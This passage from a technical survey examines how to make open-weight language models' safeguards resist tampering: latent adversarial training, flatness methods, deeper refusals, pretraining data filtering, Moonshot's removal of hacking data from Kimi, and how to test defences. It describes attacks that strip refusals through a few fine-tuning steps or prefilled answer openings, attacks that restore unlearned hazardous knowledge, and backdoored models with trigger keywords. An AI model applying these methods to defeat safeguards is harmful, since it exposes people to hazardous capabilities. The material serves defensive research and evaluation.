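### Disturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses a stronger search for the worst disturbance. Suppose f turns a prompt into internal activations and g turns those activations into an answer. LAT adds δ to f's output and trains the model to give the safe answer anyway. In the untargeted version, δ makes the safe answer as unlikely as possible. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces a targeted version, in which δ makes a particular harmful answer as likely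 as possible. The targeted search departs slightly from the shared objective, because it minimises the loss on the harmful answer instead of maximising the loss on the safe one.

The targeted version needs a harmful answer for each training prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues changed the activations only where the model reads the prompt, usually at four evenly spaced layers, and refined each change over several steps. To limit side effects, they also trained on ordinary conversations or penalised changes in the model's ordinary answers.

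In one experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT as a defence for when the developer doesn't know how a failure will be triggered. They used five models in which other researchers had planted a backdoor, a secret keyword that makes the model give harmful answers. Preference training on harmless and harmful replies, without the keyword, did little to remove the backdoors, but adding LAT worked on all five models. This method needed examples of harmful text. Untargeted LAT, which doesn't use them, did much worse against some attacks in a separate jailbreak test.

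LAT gave less protection against retraining. In models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge through other methods, 20 steps of retraining on the same two examples restored 74.7% of the lost knowledge on average, and LAT only reduced this to 59.9%. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Looking for flat regions

Training can also disturb the weights directly. The safety loss is like the height of a landscape in which each location is a set of weights. If the released model sits in a narrow hole, fine-tuning can push it up a steep side within a few steps, whereas a move of the same length in a broad valley changes the loss little.

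Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for such valleys. Researchers developed it to help models perform well on new data, and Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it to unlearning. They had found that one pass over as few as 20 examples of the removed material could bring back hazardous biology knowledge in a 7-billion-parameter model. SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that most weakens the unlearning, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. For small ρ, this is close to minimising

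ℓ(θ) + ρ · ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖

where ℓ is the unlearning loss, which is low when the model has forgotten the material. The second term penalises steepness. A step of this kind is hard to distinguish from a very short simulated attack, so the boundary between flatness methods and simulation is not sharp.

Fan and colleagues also tried smoothing the loss landscape with other methods, such as randomised smoothing, which averages the loss over random changes to the weights, and weight averaging, which combines weights from different moments in training. They report that SAM and the other smoothing methods consistently made relearning harder. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the same idea to models that process both images and text, to keep removed hallucinations from returning.

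Honest users can still train a model whose safety loss is flat if the loss on their own task is steep. But their training could damage the model's general abilities, so *SAUL* (2026) looks for weights at which both the unlearning and the model's ordinary performance are stable under small changes. It also warns that this stability doesn't by itself imply resistance to attacks that try to recover the removed knowledge.

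### What the size limit assumes

Perturbation methods don't need a list of likely adaptations, but the developer has to choose ρ, and this choice contains a rough forecast. Consider full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.00002. In its first step, the Adam optimiser moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate, so the whole model moves a distance of

0.00002 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 1.7

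One hundred steps in the same direction would cover a distance of 167, although real steps partly cancel out. A value of ρ that covers a short, cautious run may therefore be far too small for a long one. But the developer can't choose a huge value, because the gradient predicts the worst disturbance only over short distances and too much disturbance can ruin ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trying several values and found that the layers, the dataset and the size of the disturbance all influenced the results.

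Training a model to withstand a disturbance also assumes where the disturbance will occur. A model that tolerates changes to its activations at four layers may not tolerate a change to the weights of a fifth. Even with the right kind of disturbance, the landscape may be flat at the released weights but steep farther away, as it was in Guo and colleagues' Llama model after extra refusal training.

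All these methods also calculate L_safe from particular harmful requests or documents, so the developer has to know what counts as harmful, even without knowing what customers will train on. Harmful content is usually easier to specify than customers' training data, because a recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever adapts the model.

### Refusals that stop after a few words

Perturbation methods try to protect whatever behaviour safety training has produced. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that this behaviour is shallow, because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

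Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues took the pretrained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, which had received no safety training, and started their answers for them with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These few words made models without safety training look almost as safe as models with it, because text that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to give the forbidden instructions.

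Qi and colleagues also compared the pretrained and safety-trained models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the pretrained model would. As the researchers supplied more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate of attacks on the safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50%.

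Ordinary training methods explain this pattern. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, because giving half a bomb recipe before declining would be unnatural. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it generates itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so training rarely has a chance to teach it to stop partway through one.

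This makes refusals easy to remove by fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the attack success rate every two steps. The rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. Guo and colleagues restored most of a damaged model's refusals by starting its answers with an apology, which is consistent with the same explanation.

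The remedy is to train on answers that start badly and then recover. An example might begin with the first steps of a dangerous procedure, then break off and refuse, so the model has to learn to refuse at later positions too. Qi and colleagues report that this made the model more resistant to three attacks that don't change its weights: answer openings supplied by the attacker, optimised strings of tokens added to the prompt, and repeated sampling with unusual settings.

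A separate defence against fine-tuning attacks limits how far training can move the probabilities of the first few tokens. It reduced the damage but, like other defences applied during fine-tuning, it works only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses it.

Deeper refusals might still help with benign fine-tuning. If harmless training only makes the model more likely to open with "Sure", being able to refuse at the tenth or fiftieth token gives it more chances to stop. An attacker who trains on complete harmful answers changes the later tokens as well, so deeper refusals would probably make the attack harder without preventing it.

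Later work confirms that safety training can affect tokens further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces a staged training method and measures how strongly it suppresses unsafe tokens at each position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression across three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training. The models were also better at resisting unsafe answers when the opening words were supplied for them. These results don't show that the safeguard would survive a change to the weights.

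*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models already have much of what is required to refuse partway through a harmful answer. When the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn are inserted into the middle of an answer, the model's activations at those tokens separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. Activations at the ordinary words carry a much weaker signal. Only a company that runs the model itself could rely on this signal from the inserted tokens to stop a harmful answer.

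### Filtering the pretraining data

A model can't output hazardous knowledge it never learned, so *Deep Ignorance* tests whether removing hazardous biology from pretraining data protects models for longer than suppressing it afterwards. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens included extra high-quality and specialised text.

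The filter had two stages. Llama 3.3 70B extracted key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, and a program searched the training data for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, then selected which of the rest to remove. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

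The researchers compared two filters. The strong filter removed every document that the word search flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of the main pretraining data and 9.36% of the final part. The weak filter did the same in the main part but used the classifier in the final part, where it removed 4.96%. Both erred on the side of removing too much. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model received the same number of tokens.

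A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a 1,076-question version that never shows the model the options side by side and scores it by the probability it assigns to each answer. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

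*Deep Ignorance* describes an attempt to restore the filtered knowledge through both full fine-tuning and LoRA, using two passes over 24,453 documents (about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens). The filtered models resisted this attack better than models with the best post-training defences the researchers tested, and by their estimate withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning. The comparison left out TAR, which the researchers considered too expensive and delicate to train.

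The benign test is just as important for a developer with honest customers. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text for a similar number of steps didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles the model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights, so unrelated training can restore access to it.

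The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then mixed the results into the final part of pretraining. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology text helped the models guess the answers.

An attack of 10,000 steps is still modest. It took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, so anyone who can run it can probably run a longer one. The researchers expect attackers to struggle most with getting good data. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make. An attack would be much easier for someone who already has a suitable collection. The models were also small, handled only text and had no chat training,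 so it is uncertain how well filtering works for a larger model that can infer missing facts from related ones.

The amount of data removed also matters. OpenAI removed only part of gpt-oss's biology data, and this had no visible effect, perhaps because important facts appear in many documents and a model can learn them from those that remain.

### When the missing information is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool could find such text by itself.

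Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail these questions even when given the abstract. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstract, every combination of defences failed. The attacker still has to find the right document, and someone who can find it may gain little from having a model read it. This weakness matters more if the model can combine many papers into a plan that the attacker could not have made alone.

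A company that keeps its weights private can use this weakness to its advantage. It could train one filtered model for all users and give only approved biologists access to a database of the missing material.

### Why filtering works better for facts than for values

Two other teams had removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, with less success. After safety training, their filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* tested one team's models with fine-tuning attacks and found that the filtered versions weren't consistently more resistant.

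They suggest that the difference is how much a model has to know to misbehave. Modifying a virus requires precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, while insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires almost none. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words. It learns compliance from every helpful answer in its training data, so a developer could not filter compliance out without making the model useless.

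An attacker also needs far more data to restore filtered knowledge than to remove refusals. A handful of harmful examples can remove refusals because the model already has the knowledge, and training only has to change whether it answers. Training the filtered models on 300 million tokens did not fully make up for the biology they had missed.

Removing examples of bad behaviour from the training data may weaken a model's refusals. A model has to recognise a threat or a scam to decline to write one, and it learns to do so partly from text about them. This explanation is speculative, but it gives developers a reason to combine methods. They can filter out the details of pathogens, keep enough ordinary text about crime and abuse for the model to recognise them, and use safety training to teach it how to respond.

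### Moonshot's cut to Kimi's hacking skills

Hacking falls somewhere between facts and values. It depends on some specialised knowledge, but also on general programming skill that the developer wants to keep. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reported the results of removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters.

Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training scaled up. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security content in its general mid-training data, the text used between pretraining and post-training. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New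 Kimi Model*, 2026).

To measure the effect, Moonshot used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
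|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5 |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of its gain over Kimi K3. Kimi dropped from above its DeepSeek rival to below it, which satisfies the marginal standard that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, but the released model can still write a working exploit in four cases out of five. Most of the skill evidently comes from general coding practice.

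The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro after Moonshot had published the weights. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network.

No one appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost 9.5 points. An attacker would start from a better position than in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, because Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on the existing Kimi K3. The removal therefore came after pretraining and didn't affect anything the base model had already learned about security. The version that scored 90.5% also shows that this base can learn the missing skill from the right data. But OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking achieved little, and few attackers could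 match Moonshot's data or computing budget. Moonshot could settle the question by fine-tuning the released model on samples of the removed material and repeating its own test.

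## Testing against adaptations left out of training

Moonshot's safeguards have no published fine-tuning test, and Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models also give no results on tampering. They found little software for running such tests. Most of the evidence for a defence therefore comes from its inventors. According to Hossain and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defences withstood several hundred when other teams tested them.

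A more reliable test uses adaptations that the developer kept out of safety training. It also needs a precise claim, a thorough search for harmful settings, repeated runs, and measurements of how the defence affects the rest of the model.

### A claim that a test can refute

No experiment can show that a model is "tamper-resistant" in general, because people can change its weights in too many ways. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) suggest specifying which attacks a model withstands, as the makers of household safes do. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

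A developer could make a similar claim about a model:

*After up to 1,000 steps of full or LoRA fine-tuning on up to 5,000 examples, using one server with eight processors, the model answers at most 10% of our harmful test requests, unless it has also lost more than a tenth of its score on general knowledge.*

Before testing, the developer should write down the attacker's methods, data and computing budget, and the result that would disprove the claim of resistance. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to run a long attack, see where the defence breaks and claim resistance up to just before that point.

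The exception for lost knowledge exists because an attack can make a model both compliant and useless. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful settings with no limit on lost ability, full fine-tuning cut one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to help with a weapon but probably lacks the ability to do so.

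For ordinary customers, a developer might instead claim that the attack success rate rises by no more than two percentage points on average across the kinds of harmless fine-tuning in its job log. Qi and colleagues count this kind of protection as progress, provided that the developer doesn't present it as protection against attackers. The developer should also list what the claim doesn't cover, because safeguards tested only against fine-tuning may fail against interventions that need no training, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found in three open-weight models.

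### Holding out whole families

Attacks that differ only in learning rate or batch size are often similar, even if they are counted separately. Of the 26 attacks in the published tests of TAR's biosecurity model, 20 trained on the same collection of biology text that the simulated attackers had used. Only two used hazardous text from a source new to the defence, and only two used LoRA.

It is better to hold out whole families, meaning groups of adaptations that are likely to succeed or fail together. Full fine-tuning on hazardous text might be one family, whatever the learning rate. LoRA, merging, quantization and continued pretraining in another language could be others. The developer can then divide the families into three groups:

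| Group | Use |
|---|---|
| Training | The developer simulates these during safety training |
| Development | The developer uses these to compare candidate versions |
| Final test | Nobody runs these until the design is finished |

The development group is necessary because choosing the version that does best on a test is a way of fitting the model to that test. Tamirisa and colleagues say they added some of their test attacks after these had broken earlier versions of TAR. They then put one of those attacks, which combined harmless and hazardous text, into the training simulations. This was a sensible way to improve the defence, but they could no longer use the attack to test how TAR would cope with an unfamiliar one.

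They did, however, report what happened when they left that attack out of training. Let θ be the model trained against every family in the training group, and let θ₋f be a version trained without family f. The cost of not having anticipated f is

Gap(f) = L(θ₋f, f) − L(θ, f)

For TAR, we can use the percentage of hazardous biology questions the model answered correctly after the attack as the loss L. It was 58.7% when training left out this attack and 29.7% when training included it, a gap of 29 points. An undefended model scored 70.5%, so TAR lowered the score by about 41 points when training included the attack and by about 12 when it did not.

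Including the attack in training also gave some protection against attacks outside its family, though much less than against the family itself. Two of the 26 test attacks belonged to this family, and the average over all 26 fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, so the average over the other 24 must have fallen from about 43.8% to about 35.7%.

These figures come from one family and one model. To learn whether a gap of this size is typical, a developer would have to leave each family out of training in turn. With six families, that means training six versions in addition to the one that includes them all, which may be practical only with a small model.

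The loss on held-out families would also give a reasonable first guess at the damage from unseen types of adaptation, which the Good-Turing estimate does not cover. This guess is probably too low, because a family the developer thought to hold out is less surprising than one nobody has thought of.

### Searching for harmful settings

An attack with badly chosen settings can make a weak defence look strong. Qi and colleagues slightly changed the learning rate schedule in one of TAR's original test attacks. The original attack sometimes failed, but the modified one consistently restored most of the hazardous knowledge.

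They designed the change after studying why TAR worked. Fine-tuning the protected model was very unstable in the first few steps, and they suspect that this instability, rather than a loss of knowledge, had defeated some attacks. At least one person on a testing team should therefore study the defence and design an attack for it, because a standard set of attacks may miss its weak point.

Automated search can test much of what remains, and TamperBench, the toolkit from Hossain and colleagues, is the largest published example. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including TAR, whose inventors had released the weights. The nine threats were two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six kinds of malicious fine-tuning, and one attack that alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

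For each pair of model and threat, a search program ran 40 trials. In each trial, it used earlier results to pick settings such as the learning rate and number of steps, then trained the model and measured its harmfulness and general ability. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful trial in which the drop in MMLU-Pro score stayed within their 10% limit. They didn't search settings for the attack on internal representations because each run takes seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run.

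Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1. A refusal scored 0, and an answer to a harmful request scored higher if it was specific and convincing. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller search, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, so their larger size didn't protect them.

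One type of malicious fine-tuning did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models. A tester who ran only that type would have missed the worst case for the other seven.

TAR's released model did better than undefended Llama, with a worst case 0.12 lower. But before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for undefended Llama. The questions have ten options, so guessing scores 0.10. Part of the difference came from formatting, since 22% of TAR's answers didn't give a letter. When a language model graded the content of the answers instead, TAR's score rose only to 0.24.

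The limit on lost ability makes this comparison harder to interpret. Each model could lose a tenth of its own starting score, so an attacked Llama had to score at least about 0.405, while an attacked TAR model needed only about 0.162. On the 560 questions that Hossain and colleagues used, TAR's starting score of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.016, nearly as large as the permitted loss of 0.018, so chance may have affected which attacks on TAR counted. Using the same minimum score for every model would avoid this problem. With a minimum of 0.405, for example, TAR would have failed before any attack.

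Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves on three models, mostly with the settings from the original papers. Booster and three other defences changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on two of the models. Targeted Vaccine and CTRL cut the two Llama models' general scores to below 0.1, yet attacks still raised average harmfulness to at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Several of these defences were built for weaker attacks than the ones in this test, so the results are stronger evidence against broad claims of tamper resistance than evidence that the defences fail at their original aims.

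Even a search of 40 trials gives only a lower bound on the worst case. In a separate experiment, giving the attacker more harmful examples raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.7. The search can also overestimate the harm, because the highest of 40 noisy measurements is probably partly luck. To correct for this, testers can rerun the few most harmful settings with fresh random choices and new test questions, and report those results.

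### Repeating each attack

Two fine-tuning runs with the same data and settings can produce different models because the examples arrive in a different order. A number called the seed fixes this order and the other random choices in a run. A tester who uses one seed sees only one of the possible outcomes.

Qi and colleagues showed the problem on two defences. The first was RepNoise, which trains a model to turn harmful text into internal activations that look like noise. Its inventors had reported that a protected Llama-2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their test code always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues kept the same model, code and settings but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about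 as harmful as an unprotected one.

They then repeated three of TAR's original 1,000-step attacks, using five random seeds for each. In the original tests, two of these attacks had left the model's score on hazardous biology questions at chance level, and the third had raised it to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of every attack scored above 60%. The original scores were within the range of the new ones, so they were genuine, but an attacker could get a higher score by trying again.

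Replacing the inventors' training code with a widely used library made the attacks on both defences more reliable. An attacker is likely to use that library.

A simple calculation shows how many runs a tester needs. If an attack succeeds in a share r of runs, the chance that n independent runs all fail is

(1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose an attack's success rate per run, r, is 30%. A single run then makes the defence look successful 70% of the time. The attack fails in all of five runs 17% of the time, and in all of ten runs 3% of the time. If a tester sees five failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After twenty failures, the limit is about 14%. Even that rate is a concern, because someone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying.

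### How TAR's claim changed

The first version of the TAR paper, from August 2024, said that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. It reported tests against 28 attacks and resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

After Qi and colleagues reported that the results depended on the order of the data, Tamirisa and colleagues looked for the cause and found a fault in the software that fed examples to the model. The software used a default seed instead of the ones they had chosen. As a result, their tests of the defence, TAR, which were meant to use new conditions, used only data orders that had already appeared during its training.

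With the fault corrected, they saw the same variation at 1,000 steps that Qi and colleagues had seen. But for nearly all the attacks, the protection stayed consistent across data orders for 500 steps. The current version of the paper therefore claims resistance to hundreds of steps. It reports results for 26 attacks, mostly of 500 steps, each averaged over three seeds.

The corrected claim covers attacks at most about a tenth as long as the original claim did, but it has much better support. The 1,000-step attacks by Qi and colleagues don't contradict it, because they were twice as long as the attacks it covers. Tamirisa and colleagues could find the fault because they had released their model and code, so another team could repeat their tests.

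### Checking what else the defence changed

A low score on hazardous questions can have several causes, and only some of them make a model safer. When Qi and colleagues tested the first released version of TAR on hazardous biology questions in the standard test format, it scored about 25%, no better than guessing. When they put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the full answers, the score rose above 45%, so the model still had much of the knowledge.

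Tamirisa and colleagues traced this weakness to the ordinary text they had used to preserve the model's general abilities. That text contained a significant amount of the hazardous material. They cleaned the data and trained a second version, and the chat format no longer raised its score. But that version often gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

Qi and colleagues also ran both versions on tests that the original paper had not used. The figures are percentages.

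| Test | Undefended Llama | First TAR | Second TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered, first set | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered, second set | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

A developer who looked only at MMLU would have seen a loss of about ten points and missed the near-total loss of mathematical ability. MMLU is multiple choice, but the mathematics and programming tests require written answers, and the models' output on these was often nonsense. Both versions also answered harmful requests of other kinds more often than the undefended model did, probably because the new training had weakened the effect of earlier refusal training. Tests of usefulness should therefore include written answers, and tests of safety should cover subjects that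 the defence wasn't built for.

Testers can further check a safeguard that is supposed to remove knowledge by fine-tuning the model on text that doesn't contain the knowledge and then asking the hazardous questions again. If the score rises, the safeguard had hidden the knowledge without removing it. Qi and colleagues tried this on the second version of TAR, using text that TAR's training had treated as safe to keep, and the model recovered most of its score on the hazardous questions. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* passed a similar check with Wikipedia text.

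Harmfulness scores can mislead too. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model in TamperBench had an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The small model refused only slightly more often (12% compared with 10%), and it seemed safer mainly because its harmful answers were lower in quality. Reporting refusals separately from answer quality would show this.

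### Measuring the whole training path

Most studies measure a model only before and after an attack. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw harmfulness rise early in fine-tuning and then decline, so a final measurement can miss the peak. It also can't distinguish a defence that lasted for most of the attack from one that failed immediately.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. They multiply the two at each step t:

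Score(t) = Safety(t) · Capability(t)

They then calculate the area under the curve of this score and call it the tamper resistance integral. Dividing the area by the length of the attack gives an average between 0 and 1, which appears to be the scale of their published results.

Suppose three invented models each start with a safety of 0.70 and a capability of 0.60, and so a score of 0.42. Model A keeps both values until step 400, then its safety halves by step 500. Model B's safety halves in the first 100 steps. Model C collapses in the first 100 steps, so it gets every hazardous question wrong, but its capability is only 0.10.

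| Model | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

We average the scores at the two ends of each interval, then average the five results to get the last column. For A, that is (4 × 0.42 + 0.315) / 5, or about 0.40. Testing only at the beginning and end would make A and B look equal, but the area shows that A resisted for much longer.

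The measure has two weaknesses as a guide to attacks. First, an attacker willing to train for 500 steps gets the same result from A as from B, so a high average mainly shows that the attack takes longer. Second, C gets the lowest score even though the attacker ends up with a useless model. Some defenders want that outcome, but an honest customer whose training data happened to trigger the same collapse would not. A test report should therefore show the safety and capability curves separately, along with the most harmful checkpoint that is still useful.

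Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models after four kinds of full fine-tuning. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini came first with a score of 0.358, and TAR came last. They report TAR's score as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another, but both are below the next-lowest score, 0.194. Averaged over the attacks, TAR scored 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability. A model that guesses on four-choice questions would score about 0.75 for safety, so TAR's higher score suggests it often gave no valid answer, which the test counts as safe.

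Small differences in the ranking mean little. A Llama-3 model with latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama-3.1 model scored 0.316, but changing the attack's batch size moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, and each test used only 100 questions. The ranking is therefore good evidence that TAR damages capability, but almost no evidence that latent adversarial training helps.

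### Reporting the mean and the worst case

The average over a list of attacks depends on which attacks the testers included. Tamirisa and colleagues found that LoRA largely defeated TAR, as did Qi and colleagues. But LoRA accounted for only two of the 28 attacks in Tamirisa and colleagues' original tests, so it barely affected the average in their main table.

In an invented example, 24 attacks with full fine-tuning leave a model's score on hazardous questions at 30%, while two attacks with LoRA raise it to 68%.

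| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over the 26 attacks | 33% |
| Average with the two methods counted equally | 49% |
| Average if 80% of attackers use LoRA | 60% |
| Worst case | 68% |

The first figure isn't useful to a developer, although it looks reassuring. Its weights come from the list of tests rather than the adaptation distribution, so it is neither an expected loss nor the worst case. For a claim about attackers, the developer should report the worst case in each family, along with the budget, the number of runs and how many succeeded. The developer should also report results for held-out families separately from results for families used in training, since a combined average would hide the gap between them.

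If the model fails on a held-out family, the developer will want to train against it. That family then belongs to the training group, and the next version needs a new held-out family for its final test. Public benchmarks become less informative in the same way. Anyone building a defence can now train against TamperBench's attacks, so good results on them will become weaker evidence unless outside testers keep adding attacks that developers haven't seen.

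## Does anticipation beat generic robustness?

When a model fails on an adaptation that nobody simulated, the developer can add that adaptation to the simulations and train again. This takes compute that could instead go into making the safeguard tolerate weight changes in general. Which use is better depends on whether later adaptations move the weights in directions the developer can predict.

### What a forecast adds in theory

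Let δ be the change that an adaptation makes to the released weights θ. If δ is small, the safety loss afterwards is roughly

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ · δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the safety loss, which gives its slope in each direction, and H is its Hessian, which gives its curvature. Different adaptations produce different changes. If μ is the average of δ and M is the average of δδᵀ, the expected added loss is

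gᵀμ + ½ · tr(HM)

The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The diagonal entries of M are the average squared movements in each direction, so the second term is large when adaptations often move far in directions where the safety loss curves steeply. The first term matters only if the loss still has a slope at the released weights, and safety training rarely reduces that slope all the way to zero. For very small changes, any remaining slope matters most, because halving every change halves the first term and quarters the second.

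Now suppose that the changes have no preferred direction. Then μ is zero and M is the same in every direction. For changes of length σ in a model with n weights, the expected added loss is

σ² · tr(H) / 2n

Springer and colleagues derive this result for random weight changes. Li and colleagues make much the same assumption in a proposition meant to explain why ResAlign works. Under that assumption, simulating customers only lowers the total curvature, which a flatness method can do without simulating anyone. A forecast therefore helps only if the weight changes favour some directions over others.

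### An example with two directions

Suppose an invented model has two directions, with curvatures of 8 and 2, and no slope. The developer forecasts M = diag(0.1, 1), so they expect later changes to go mostly along the second direction. Training can remove two units of curvature in total, and each unit is equally hard to remove in either direction. The table gives the expected added loss both when the forecast is right and when the true M is the reverse, diag(1, 0.1).

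| Where training removes curvature | Curvatures left | Forecast right | Forecast reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8 and 2 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Where the developer expects changes | 8 and 0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Evenly | 7 and 1 | 0.85 | 3.55 |
| Where the loss is steepest | 6 and 2 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

Following the forecast leaves a loss of 0.4 if the forecast is right, compared with 0.85 for an even split. If the forecast is reversed, following it leaves a loss of 4.0, compared with 3.55 for the even split. The difference is 0.45 either way, so anticipation does better on average here only if the forecast is right more than half the time.

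All three protected models have the same total curvature (a trace of 8), so a developer who measured only the trace couldn't tell them apart. Flattening the steepest direction gives the lowest loss in the worse of the two cases, so it is the natural choice for a worst-case objective.

The break-even point of one half also depends on how the forecast goes wrong. If later changes are spread evenly, with M = diag(0.55, 0.55), every protected model has a loss of 2.2, so following the forecast does no worse than generic robustness. It does worse only when people move the weights mainly in directions that the developer neglected.

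A developer who is unsure can average the possible forecasts, because the expected loss is proportional to M. If the forecast above has an 80% chance of being right and a 20% chance of being reversed, the average is diag(0.28, 0.82), which still favours the second direction, but less strongly. In a real model, removing curvature from one direction probably gets harder as more is removed, which is another reason to spread the effort.

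### Real changes have a direction

Random weight changes would hardly ever damage safety, so Springer and colleagues take the damage seen in practice as evidence that real changes are structured. They also cite a pruning study in which altering a particular 3% of a model's weights caused its safety to collapse, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect.

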